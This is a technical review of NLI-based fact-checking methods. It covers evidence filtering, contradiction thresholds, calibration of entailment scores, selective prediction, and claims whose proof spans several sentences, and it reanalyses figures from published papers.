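Adding more text raised accuracy in at least one case. *Team Papelo* (2019), a FEVER system, went from using five retrieved sentences to using up to the first fifty sentences of each article, and its test accuracy rose from 57.5% to 61.1%. The extra text probably contained evidence that the sentence search had missed. The system's entailment model had also trained on retrieved sentences, so it had presumably learned to handle some irrelevant ones.

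### Filtering sentences before scoring

The most direct remedy is to remove irrelevant sentences before the NLI model scores them. A checker can keep fewer of the top-ranked sentences, but then it loses evidence. For claims where every sentence kept is irrelevant, the table combines the retrieval results from *An Experimental Study* with the illustrative 3% error rate.

| Sentences kept | Claims with no evidence sentence kept | Chance of a false contradiction |
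| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44% | 3% |
| 3 | 16% | 9% |
| 5 | 6% | 14% |

On those 166 claims, the F1 score averaged over support and refute was 0.571 using only the top sentence and 0.645 taking the maxima over five. The comparison favors keeping more sentences because every claim in the set had evidence, so it could not show how many claims without evidence the checker would have refuted because of the extra sentences.

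A filter based on shared words or topic would also miss many of the irrelevant sentences that cause false contradictions. Every sentence in RefNLI came from a passage that BM25 ranked in the top ten for its claim. A similarity score would probably rate the two boat sentences as highly relevant to each other, though they may describe different sinkings. Alt and colleagues found that NLI scores rank partial evidence worse than similarity scores do, so NLI scores are not an obvious substitute.

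A better filter would check whether the sentence concerns the same person, event and time as the claim. *CoVer* (2026) does this only for claims that look supported. It makes another model call to check the supporting evidence, and if that evidence concerns a different entity, time or scope, it rejects the support and counts the claim as refuted. This can prevent false support, but it can't prevent false refutation because claims that already look refuted aren't checked. Applying the same check to the refuting sentences would address false contradictions directly.

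### Restoring titles and names

Retrieval often separates a sentence from the words that identify its subject. A simple fix is to put the page title in front of each sentence. *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking* (2021) does this with Wikipedia titles, following several earlier FEVER systems. For the Sabbir Khan claim, the title could show whether "he" is Khan, which could help the model distinguish a real contradiction from a sentence about someone else. It can also help recover supporting evidence that refers to its subject only by a pronoun.

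In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) trained a model to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for instance by changing "The series" to "The series The Good Place". They used the rewritten sentences to check answers to questions, and their results were worse without this step. This is good evidence that restoring names helps NLI in general, but they measured how well the scores identified correct answers, not how many false contradictions the rewriting removed.

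A model can also read more of the source. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) gives its model the claim along with the title and full text of a research abstract. One example claim is "Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms". According to the key sentence in the abstract, there is no evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen, but that sentence does not mention COVID-19, which appears in the title.

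Titles can solve only part of the problem because they help most with ambiguous pairs, which make up 12% of the original RefNLI sample. In the 79% that are neutral, a human reader can already see that the sentence doesn't settle the claim, but the model wrongly reports a contradiction. A title might still help the model detect some of these mismatches.

### Raising the threshold for longer evidence

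A checker can also use a higher contradiction threshold when it has more sentences to search. To keep the chance of a false contradiction at 5% per claim, the false contradiction rate per irrelevant sentence has to be about 1% for 5 sentences, 0.17% for 30 and 0.05% for 100. The developer scores a large sample of irrelevant sentences and chooses the threshold that gives the required rate.

Setting a threshold reliably takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.17%, a sample of 1,000 irrelevant sentences would contain only one or two false contradictions, which is too few. The sentences also have to resemble real search results, since random ones would be too easy to classify.

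The method works only if true contradictions score higher than false ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a true contradiction scored higher than another pair about 91% of the time, so a stricter threshold should remove some errors. A stricter threshold would do little for bart-large-mnli, which often gives both true and false contradictions a score of about 0.99.

If the threshold rises with the number of sentences, the same evidence can lead to different verdicts. A real contradiction that scores 0.90 might refute a claim when 5 sentences are retrieved but not when 100 are. Retrieving more sentences could therefore reverse a refutation, which is impossible with a fixed threshold.

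Giri and colleagues dealt with the problem by using only entailment in their NLI check and ignoring contradiction. This keeps harmless off-topic documents from being counted as contradictions, but it also removes the main sign that a document conflicts with an answer. The entailment check alone detected none of the altered cases in a document collection that they had partly altered to contain misinformation.

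### Training on mismatched pairs

If models make false contradictions because they have seen too few unrelated pairs, developers can add some to the training data, and such pairs are easy to make. *InferES* (2022), a Spanish NLI dataset, includes many neutral pairs made by matching sentences at random, sometimes within a topic and sometimes across topics. Annotators checked 240 neutral pairs and confirmed 237.

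*SciFact-Open* gives the best evidence of the effect. Wadden and colleagues tested models developed for a collection of about 5,000 abstracts on a collection of 500,000. The models were trained with different ratios of irrelevant to relevant abstracts. The table combines supporting and refuting abstracts.

| Model | Irrelevant per relevant abstract in training | Precision, 5,000 → 500,000 | Recall, 5,000 → 500,000 | F1 on 500,000 |
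| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerT5erini | 0 | 64.0% → 25.0% | 73.0% → 67.2% | 36.4% |
| MultiVerS, fewer irrelevant | 10 | 63.0% → 49.6% | 73.0% → 53.0% | 51.3% |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 73.8% → 73.6% | 71.2% → 40.7% | 52.4% |

Without irrelevant training pairs, precision fell sharply on the larger collection. With 20 irrelevant pairs for each relevant one, precision held steady, but recall fell by 30 points. The figures imply that VerT5erini made about 3.3 wrong findings per claim, while MultiVerS made about one for every four claims. Some of these findings may be correct, because Wadden and colleagues counted every unannotated abstract as irrelevant.

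VerT5erini also differs in design from the other two, so the first row is not a controlled comparison. The two versions of MultiVerS share a design, and the extra irrelevant pairs raised precision and lowered recall with almost no change in F1. The higher ratio suits a checker that lets one contradicting sentence decide the verdict, but a tool that shows possible evidence to a human reader might do better with the lower ratio.

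Chen and colleagues instead removed entailment and contradiction pairs whose sentences shared few words, reasoning that these labels probably depended on the shared-situation assumption. They measured overlap as the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and dropped pairs that scored 0.15 or less. They then resampled the neutral pairs to rebalance the labels.

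The filter raised contradiction precision from 15.8% to 20.3% but lowered recall from 92.4% to 84.8%. False contradictions fell from 326 to 220, and true ones from 61 to 56. Leaving MultiNLI out of the training data did about as well, with 209 false contradictions and 60 true ones. Entailment precision also rose, to 32.3%. The published comparison lists its starting value as 15.8%, but that appears to be the contradiction figure copied by mistake. The main results list 25.8%, so the improvement was probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

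Word overlap only roughly indicates whether a label depends on the assumption. The race-car pair scores 1/17, or 0.06, because its sentences share only the word "a", so the filter would correctly drop it. The boat pair scores 6/8, or 0.75, so the filter would keep it if annotators had labeled it a contradiction. The boat pair is the more dangerous example because search results also tend to share many words with the claim.

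Random mismatches have the same weakness. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a model can recognize an easy "not enough information" example from its topic alone. In harder examples, the evidence is related to the claim but incomplete, and a model may mistake the overlap for support. A model probably needs training pairs about similar places with different prices, not just pairs about unrelated subjects, to learn to reject the castle's admission price as evidence about the museum.

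## Thresholds and the verdict "not enough evidence"

A checker with separate maxima for entailment and contradiction returns "not enough evidence" when neither maximum reaches its threshold. This verdict usually has no score of its own, so the thresholds for support and refute also determine how often it occurs.

*R2VC* sets both thresholds at 0.60 and uses a margin of 0.10. The museum claim's maxima, 0.91 and 0.85, both pass the thresholds but differ by less than the margin, so the claim would presumably be labeled "uncertain". A claim with maxima of 0.55 and 0.02 would also be "uncertain", although there is almost no evidence against it. Lowering the thresholds to 0.50 would change that verdict to "true".

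"Not enough evidence" is a verdict about the evidence, and it can be right or wrong. A checker can give it with high confidence, for example when all five retrieved sentences describe the museum's architecture. Abstention, by contrast, means withholding a verdict, whatever it was. R2VC labels both "uncertain", so a correct refutation withheld for low confidence counts as a wrong answer on the benchmark.

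R2VC also requires a combined verifier score of at least 0.55. As printed, this rule would block nearly every clear refutation, because the score rises with entailment and falls with contradiction even when the proposed verdict is "false". A claim with maxima of 0.02 for entailment and 0.98 for contradiction scores at most −0.07, so the system would return "uncertain". A checker that never refuted anything could not have a macro-F1 above 0.67, but R2VC reports 0.857 on FEVER, so the program probably doesn't follow the printed rule.

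### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the labels it assigns with a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. A developer can then choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. If only 60% of those labels are correct, the model is overconfident, and a threshold of 0.8 lets through twice as many errors as intended.

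The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

error = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 28 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

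The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A developer divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and chooses the temperature that best fits a set of labeled examples. In the example of the dogs in the field, where the logits were 3, 1 and −1, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of entailment from 0.867 to 0.665. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

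*Safety-Flag* points out that temperature scaling changes the probabilities in a two-way decision but keeps items in the same order. With three labels, the order can change. Suppose one sentence has logits of 2 for entailment and 0 for each of the other labels, and another has 6 for entailment, 4.8 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Their entailment probabilities are 0.79 and 0.77. At a temperature of 3 they become 0.49 and 0.55, so the maximum entailment score now comes from a different sentence. A developer who adds temperature scaling to a claim checker should therefore choose its thresholds again.

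### How well calibrated NLI models are

Recent measurements mostly contradict Cherif's description of the entailment probability as "a calibrated measure of factual support". In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ChaosNLI to test two models trained on MultiNLI. ChaosNLI contains 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, each labelled by 100 people. They counted a prediction as right if it matched the label of a randomly drawn annotator, which penalised confident predictions on pairs where people disagreed.

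| Calibration method | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v3-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Temperature fitted to one random annotator per pair | 2.8% | 3.2% |

Majority labels leave a large error because they discard disagreement. If 60 of 100 people choose entailment, the majority label is entailment, and fitting to that label pushes the probability toward 1 rather than 0.6. Using one random annotator's label per pair avoids this problem and costs less than a majority vote.

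The raw errors of 28% and 36% probably overstate the problem for ordinary pairs, because ChaosNLI concentrates on ambiguous ones. Dogah (2026) reports in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* that a BERT-large model trained on SNLI needed almost no correction on held-out validation pairs, where its best temperature was about 0.98. Its calibration error on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI was still 15.5%. A developer who checks calibration on clear examples may therefore not notice that it is poor on ambiguous ones.

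Scores for actual claims have done better in some tests. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared claims from machine-written biographies with other answers from the same language model. Entailment scores had calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.15 across five language models when used to estimate whether a claim was true. Scores based on the absence of contradiction had larger errors, from 0.16 to 0.61, probably because an answer that never mentions a claim doesn't contradict it.

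*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.05 for AlignScore, which scores how well a text supports a claim, on claims checked against retrieved documents. This shows that good calibration is possible for this kind of task, although AlignScore is not an ordinary three-label NLI model.

### Why the maximum needs its own calibration

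Even if every pair score were calibrated, the maximum for a claim generally would not be. Suppose an NLI model gives 100 claim-sentence pairs an entailment probability of 0.9 and all other pairs zero. If 90 of the 100 are real entailments and none of the other pairs are, the model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the 90 correct pairs belong to 30 claims, three for each, while the 10 errors fall on 10 other claims. Then 40 claims have a maximum of 0.9, but only 30 of them, or 75%, have real support. Taking the maximum reduces the three correct scores for each supported claim to one, but keeps all 10 errors.

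The maximum can also be too low. If ten sentences each independently have a 10% chance of entailing a claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the maximum is only 0.10. Whether the maximum is too high or too low depends on the number of sentences and how their errors cluster, so no general formula can convert it into a probability.

A developer can calibrate the final score on whole claims. R2VC fits a logistic regression on 10,000 held-out claims to predict whether its verdict is right. The inputs include the verifier score, the number of evidence passages, and how many of the language model's sampled answers agree. Without this step, calibration error on FEVER rose from 0.013 to 0.031 and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.5%. These results come from a complete system built around a language model, so they provide little evidence about NLI scores alone. The "NLI-only"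 row in the same comparison repeats all eight figures for the plain language model.

A calibration fitted on one collection of claims can fail on another with a different share of supported claims. Suppose a score of 0.80 is the correct probability of support when half of all claims are supported. The evidence then multiplies the odds of support by four. If only one claim in ten is supported, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the same evidence raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31.

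*Just Ask Jev* (2026) found this kind of problem with Jev, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities and tested as a detector of AI alignment failures. Its calibration error was 0.047 when all 31 benchmarks were pooled, but the median error within a single benchmark was 0.168. Perfect calibration would still have given a median of 0.074 because the samples were small. Jev usually ranked cases well, but its average probability did not match the share of positive cases.

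Choosing a new threshold for each benchmark from a few labeled examples can correct a poor threshold or make a good one worse. Ten examples raised the median F1 score from 0.706, at a threshold of 0.5, to 0.793. But on labels that the researchers had validated, a threshold fitted on ten examples lowered F1 by 0.025.

A checker can also weight the labels directly. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), an entry in a citation-checking competition with four labels, multiplies each label's probability by a fixed weight and takes the highest result. The weights were 1.40, 0.90, 0.65 and 1.00, with 0.65 for citations that only match the topic. They are meant to raise macro-F1, not to produce accurate probabilities. A checker could use this method to make "not enough evidence" more or less common if its labeled examples include that verdict.

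### A threshold chosen without the third verdict

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* shows what can happen when the labeled examples do not include "not enough evidence". The researchers built a benchmark of 2,035 claims from two datasets, SciFact for scientific claims and CliniFact for claims about clinical research:

| Correct verdict | SciFact | CliniFact | Total |
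| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 296 | 562 | 858 |
| Refute | 152 | 0 | 152 |
| Not enough evidence | 0 | 1,025 | 1,025 |

Each claim comes with one source document. A search component ranks the document's sentences, weighting similarity of meaning at 0.9 and shared words at 0.1, and keeps the top five. Laurer's DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli, without further training, then scores each sentence against the claim.

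The researchers used another 166 SciFact claims, 108 supported and 58 refuted, to choose an aggregation rule. They tried every threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 and averaged F1 over the two verdicts.

| Rule | Best threshold | Macro-F1 on 166 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance-weighted ratio | 0.52 | 0.724 |
| Separate maxima, larger score wins | 0.50 | 0.645 |
| Top-ranked sentence only | 0.60 | 0.571 |

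They had removed all SciFact claims without evidence, so any verdict of "not enough evidence" counted as an error. This favored rules that rarely return it. The ratios for entailment and contradiction add up to one, so at a threshold of 0.50 one of them always passes. At 0.52, the rule returns "not enough evidence" only if the entailment ratio falls between 0.48 and 0.52. The rule that uses separate maxima can return it whenever no sentence reaches the threshold, so it is not surprising that this rule did best at the lowest threshold tested.

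The researchers chose the ratio with a threshold of 0.52 and ran it on the full benchmark, where its macro-F1 over all three verdicts was 0.316. Accuracy was 37.4%, below the 50.4% from always answering "not enough evidence". Of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, the checker identified 47, a recall of 0.05. It marked 447 of the others as supported and 531 as refuted. The published precision of 0.69 for "not enough evidence" implies that the checker returned that verdict for only about 70 of the 2,035 claims.

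The immediate cause is that the ratio ignores the neutral probability. For one CliniFact claim without enough evidence, 97% of the relevance-weighted probability was neutral. The remaining 3% contained slightly more entailment than contradiction, giving a ratio of 0.551, and the checker returned "support". For another claim, 96% was neutral and the ratio was 0.517. The checker returned "not enough evidence", but the claim was supported.

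Separate maxima would probably have handled the 97% claim correctly. Suppose one of its five sentences had an entailment or contradiction probability of 0.5 and a share w of the total relevance weight. That sentence alone would contribute 0.5w to the part of the weighted probability that is not neutral. Since that part is only 3%,

0.5w ≤ 0.03, so w ≤ 0.06

With equal weights, each sentence would have a share of 0.20. A sentence could therefore have reached the 0.50 threshold only if its relevance was far below average. Dividing the 3% between the two labels according to the ratio gives tighter limits of 3.3% of the weight for entailment and 2.7% for contradiction.

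The argument is weaker for the other errors. About 600 of the 978 misclassified claims had more than 90% of their weighted probability on neutral. With 10% left over, the limit on w is 0.20, so a sentence of slightly below-average relevance could still have passed. If separate maxima had corrected all 600, recall on "not enough evidence" would have risen from 5% to about 63%. The researchers did not run that rule on the full benchmark, so its actual recall there is unknown.

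Another problem with the benchmark is that every refuted claim comes from SciFact and every claim without enough evidence comes from CliniFact, so the two groups differ in subject and style as well as in evidence. A program that ignored the evidence and answered "support" for every SciFact claim and "not enough evidence" for every CliniFact claim would get 65% right. The NLI checker's accuracy was 74.3% on SciFact and 27.0% on CliniFact. Some of that drop may come from the clinical language, but the aggregation rule probably caused most of it, given the high neutral probabilities.

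### Three language models on the same sentences

The researchers gave three small language models the same five sentences and told them to choose one of the three verdicts without using outside knowledge.

| Checker | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1, support | F1, refute | F1, not enough evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLI with ratio | 37.4% | 0.316 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.720 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
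| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 0.794 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 0.639 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

The language models scored far higher, but this is a poor comparison of the models themselves. The language models could choose "not enough evidence" directly, while the NLI checker relied on a rule that almost never returned that verdict. The language models also read all five sentences together. On SciFact, where every claim is supported or refuted, the NLI checker scored 74.3%, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%.

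The models also made different mistakes. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims. Llama gave that answer for 61 of the 152 refuted claims. Mistral marked 57 refuted claims as supported, compared with 2 for Qwen3.

The researchers had expected a combination of the NLI checker and the language model to work best. Their fusion rule returned support or refute only if the two agreed, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. It lowered macro-F1 for all three language models, from 0.794 to 0.739 for Qwen3, from 0.720 to 0.673 for Llama, and from 0.639 to 0.599 for Mistral.

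The rule could change a language model's answer only from support or refute to "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, this corrected 11 errors and created 133 new ones. For Llama the numbers were 29 and 145, and for Mistral 77 and 178. On SciFact, where "not enough evidence" is never the right answer, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points. When the two checkers disagreed, the language model was right 76% to 78% of the time and the NLI checker 12% to 14%, so giving each an equal veto made little sense.

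Disagreement between Qwen3 and the NLI checker was still a sign that a verdict was less reliable. When the two agreed, which happened for 30.8% of claims, they were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3 on all claims. If the system had withheld its verdict whenever they disagreed, it would have answered fewer than a third of the claims, with an error rate of 8.8%. The fusion rule instead treated disagreement as proof that the source lacked evidence. Agreement was less useful with Mistral, where the shared verdicts were right 78.1% of the time, barely more than Mistral's 77.2% on all claims.

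### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means withholding some answers to make fewer mistakes on the others. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between the share of examples a system answers (coverage) and its error rate on those answers (selective risk).

Selective prediction reduces risk, the share of returned verdicts that are wrong, only if the low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often than the others. Suppose a checker gets 70 of 100 claims right and withholds its 20 least confident verdicts. If 14 of those 20 were wrong, 16 errors remain among 80 verdicts, and the risk falls from 30% to 20%. If 6 were wrong, the risk stays at 30%, the same as withholding verdicts at random would give on average. If 4 were wrong, 26 errors remain and the risk rises to 32.5%.

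Only the order of the confidence scores matters when choosing which 20 verdicts to withhold. A checker could halve all its scores, which would ruin their calibration, and still withhold the same 20. Researchers therefore have to test calibration and ranking separately.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* measures confidence as the absolute difference between the maximum entailment and contradiction scores. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) scores each claim by the signed difference. The size of the difference is a reasonable measure of confidence in "support" or "refute", because a large value means strong evidence on one side and little on the other.

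The margin between the two maxima is a poor measure of confidence in "not enough evidence". When the search returned only the irrelevant sentences about the river and the architect, the museum claim had maxima of 0.04 and 0.02. "Not enough evidence" is clearly the right verdict, but the system would withhold it because the margin is only 0.02. One minus the larger maximum, here 0.96, would be a better measure for this verdict.

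*Knowing When Not to Answer* proves that selective risk cannot rise as coverage falls. The proof assumes that answers in any lower-confidence band have an error rate at least as high as that of all the answers above the band. Withholding the band then removes answers that are no more accurate than those kept. The reasoning is sound, but experiments are needed to show whether the margin meets the assumption.

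### Testing the reported gains

The paper tests the system on SciFact and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. It compares six language models for splitting the claims and questions into conditions, keeping the NLI model and thresholds the same. All the published accuracies are multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 examples per dataset.

The SciFact results are peculiar. With three of the six language models, accuracy is 0.395 and macro-F1 is 0.189. These numbers would fit a test set in which every correct verdict is "not enough evidence". Every time the system gave that verdict it would be right, so its precision would be 1, and its recall would equal its accuracy, a. Then

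F1 = 2a / (1 + a) = 0.79 / 1.395 = 0.566

The F1 scores for support and refute would be zero, because no claim has those labels, and the average of the three would be 0.566 / 3, or 0.189. The same formula reproduces the macro-F1 for the other three language models to within 0.001.

A system that always gave the same verdict would also score 0.395 accuracy and 0.189 macro-F1 if 39.5% of the claims had that label. Another experiment in the paper rules out this explanation. With the NLI check turned off, the system always answers "not enough evidence", and it scores 1.000 accuracy and 0.333 macro-F1 on SciFact. A constant answer can be right every time only if every claim has that label. As expected, accuracy was 0.000 when the researchers forced the system to give a definite answer instead.

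SciFact contains many supported and refuted claims, and the paper does not state why none appear in the results. The researchers call the perfect score illusory and attribute it to a default that matches "the majority or null label". Defaulting to the majority label would produce a score of 1.000 only if every claim had that label. The SciFact results therefore measure how often the system avoids the support and refute labels, not how well it verifies claims.

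The risk figures for SciFact are also hard to explain. With GPT-4o mini, risk falls from 0.605 at full coverage to 0.561 at 90% and 0.506 at 80%. These values match what we would get if every withheld answer was wrong, since 1 − 0.395/0.9 is 0.561 and 1 − 0.395/0.8 is 0.506. All the correct answers were "not enough evidence", so the system must have given those higher confidence than the supports and refutations it withheld.

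The margin should produce nearly the opposite order. A version that did not split claims had almost the same risk at 80% coverage (0.502). In that version, "not enough evidence" means both maxima were below their thresholds, which usually makes the margin small. The program may have calculated confidence for this verdict differently.

PubMedQA is a better test because its labels vary. The table compares the error rate at full coverage (one minus accuracy) with the published risks at lower coverage.

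| Language model | Full coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5 large | 0.440 | 0.451 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.515 | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| DeepSeek | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| Mistral Large | 0.625 | 0.651 | 0.663 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.656 |

For all six, withholding the least confident answers raised the error rate among the rest. With 200 questions, FLAN-T5's figures correspond to 88 errors, 74 among the 160 answers it kept (46%) and 14 among the 40 it withheld (35%).

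These differences could be due to chance. A bound in the paper implies that a risk measured on 160 answers may be off by about 11 points at 95% confidence. The six rows are also not independent, because they share the same questions and NLI model. The results do not support treating a small margin as a sign of a wrong answer, though they do not prove that it is a sign of a correct one.

Between 80% and 100% coverage, risk on PubMedQA was higher than at full coverage for every model, and withholding answers never changed it by more than 4.5 points. The choice of language model changed the error rate by up to 21 points. The researchers interpret their results very differently, saying that risk declines sharply on both datasets as coverage falls, often to half its original level, and that abstention matters more than the choice of language model. Their curves extend to much lower coverage, where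 risk on PubMedQA may well fall.

The paper's summary measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, looks more favorable. For GPT-5.2 on PubMedQA it is 0.464, well below the error rate of 0.650 at full coverage. But the calculation seems to count risk as zero at zero coverage, which lowers the area. With the NLI check turned off, the system gives every PubMedQA question the same answer with the same confidence, and 82.5% of its answers are wrong. Because equal confidence provides no way to rank the answers, the area should be 0.825, but the published value is half that, 0.413. When every forced answer on SciFact was wrong, the area should have been 1, but the published values are 0.843 and 0.833.

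A confidence score that ranks most answers well can still miss an important kind of error. The R2VC researchers examined 250 of their system's mistakes and found that confidence was highest when the cause was poor retrieval, most often a page about the wrong person or thing, and lowest when the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous. Raising the threshold would remove many of the ambiguous cases first, but a sentence about the wrong museum could still produce a confident verdict.

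## Claims and proofs that span several sentences

Some claims follow from two sentences together but from neither one alone. *GEAR* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2019) discusses the FEVER claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist." One sentence on Jardine's Wikipedia page describes him as an American musician who co-founded the Beach Boys. The next says that he is best known as the band's rhythm guitarist. Neither sentence gives both his nationality and his instrument, so an accurate NLI model labels the claim neutral against each. The maximum entailment and contradiction scores both stay low, and the checker returns "not enough evidence" for a claim that the page supports.

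### Why a better aggregation rule does not help

Suppose an NLI model gives each of the two Jardine sentences 0.15 for entailment, 0.83 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, and gives the same scores to "Jardine is a US citizen". The two original sentences together prove the claim, but if the citizenship sentence replaces the guitarist sentence, the pair establishes only his nationality. An aggregation rule receives identical numbers for both pairs, so it must return the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. This is true of the maximum, the mean, noisy-or and any formula trained on the scores.

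A more accurate NLI model would not solve the problem, because a perfect one would give every sentence in both cases a neutral probability of 1, making the maximum entailment and contradiction scores 0. Rules that add up weak scores, such as noisy-or, can reach the right answer by luck, but they would give the same score if every sentence were about Jardine's nationality.

### How common such claims are

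The usual estimate is that 17% of FEVER claims need several sentences of evidence. Zhou and colleagues put it at nearly 39%, but they count every claim labeled "not enough information". Their multi-sentence subset has 7,870 development claims, of which 6,666 have that label. The other 1,204 are supported or refuted claims that no single sentence settles, and they make up 9% of all such labeled claims in the development set, counting both supported and refuted. This is lower than 17%, perhaps because the subset leaves out claims that also have a one-sentence proof.

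Claims not written for a benchmark seem to need several sentences of evidence much more often. For *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) took sentences from Wikipedia and had crowd workers compare them with the web pages they cite. More than 90% of the claims with full or partial support needed more than one evidence sentence, and the average was 3.1. The dataset leans toward difficult cases because Kamoi and colleagues kept only 16% of their original claims, dropping those with one part and those that an older entailment model marked as fully entailed.

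### Context lost in splitting

Cutting a document into sentences can also create the problem. The sentence about Jardine's instrument begins with "He", so by itself it doesn't establish who plays the guitar. The Plankalkül example from Metropolitansky and Larson had the same cause, since the language appeared in the sentence only as "it".

*A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking* presents "Moscovium is a transactinide element" as a claim that needs several sentences of evidence. One sentence on the Moscovium page, "In the periodic table, it is a p-block transactinide element," would be enough if "Moscovium" replaced "it". Some of the multi-sentence claims in FEVER therefore need only one sentence of evidence once the missing name is supplied. Putting the page title in front of each sentence, or rewriting each sentence to stand alone, can supply it.

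These remedies help much less with the Jardine claim. With his name restored, the second sentence becomes "Al Jardine is best known as the Beach Boys' rhythm guitarist", which still doesn't state his nationality. A program can restore names before it receives a claim, but it can't add the rest of the proof that early, because what is missing depends on the claim.

### Joining sentences into one premise

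The simplest remedy on the evidence side is to give the NLI model both sentences at once, using windows of neighboring sentences. The Jardine sentences are the first two on his page, so a window of two is enough. With overlapping windows of w sentences, two sentences share a window only if they are at most w − 1 positions apart. Non-overlapping windows are riskier because they can split neighbors. With windows of three, one in three pairs of adjacent sentences is separated.

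Windows can't join sentences from different pages. Zhou and colleagues give the example "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." One page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another describes that county as the country's most populous. *Hierarchical Evidence Set Modeling for Automated Fact Extraction and Verification* (Subramanian and Lee, 2020) reports that 12.5% of FEVER claims have evidence on more than one page, which would be most of the claims that need several sentences of evidence.

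For such claims, a checker can retrieve sentences first and join them afterwards. It could also test every pair of retrieved sentences. Five sentences form 10 pairs, so testing the pairs as well as the single sentences would take 15 model runs instead of 5. Thirty sentences form 435 pairs. Each extra premise also adds a chance of a false contradiction. At the illustrative error rate of 3% used earlier, the chance of at least one false contradiction would rise from 14% with 5 premises to 37% with 15, if errors were independent.

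Kamoi and colleagues compared single-sentence premises with longer ones, which were chunks of up to 256 tokens, or about 18 sentences. They used T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, and took the maximum entailment score over all the premises from the cited pages. The reported scores are for whole claims, and F1 is for the label "supported".

| Premise | Training data | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
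| Single sentences | ANLI | 0.480 | 41.9% |
| Chunks | ANLI | 0.643 | 75.1% |
| Single sentences | ANLI + WICE | 0.580 | 62.8% |
| Chunks | ANLI + WICE | 0.721 | 79.1% |
| Top-ranked sentences, joined | ANLI + WICE | 0.711 | 79.3% |
| Sentences chosen by annotators, joined | ANLI + WICE | 0.780 | 84.4% |

Without training on WICE, taking the maximum over single sentences gave a slightly lower F1 than calling every claim supported, which would score 0.496. This comparison is a little unfair to single sentences, because ANLI's premises are short paragraphs. But the best tested model trained on single-sentence premises scored only 0.527, well below the result for chunks.

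Chunks also need fewer model runs here, because the cited pages average about 120 sentences, which fit into roughly seven chunks. But the highest score now points to an 18-sentence passage, so a reader has to search it for the sentences that matter.

### What longer premises cost

Joining only the top-ranked sentences did no better than taking the maximum over chunks, although joining the annotators' sentences did much better. This is probably because the system ranks sentences by their pair scores, which are low for a sentence that contains only half of a proof. Alt and colleagues had the same problem when they used NLI scores to rank evidence.

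Kamoi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training the model with a third label, "partially supported". They ranked sentences by the probability of "supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported", so a sentence containing half of a proof could get a fairly high score. The F1 score for finding the right sentences was 0.226 for the model trained only on ANLI, 0.565 after further training on WICE, and 0.909 for people. Some of the model's gain must come from training on similar documents rather than from the extra label.

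Joining sentences can also make the premise too long for the model. Zhou and colleagues built one baseline that joined up to five sentences into a single premise and another that scored each sentence separately. Joining improved accuracy on the development set by only 0.37 points, from 73.30% to 73.67%. But they limited the joined evidence to 240 tokens, an average of 48 for each of five sentences, so truncation may have removed some of the evidence. A higher limit would not always prevent this, because five sentences of 128 tokens each total 640 tokens, and many NLI models accept only 512.

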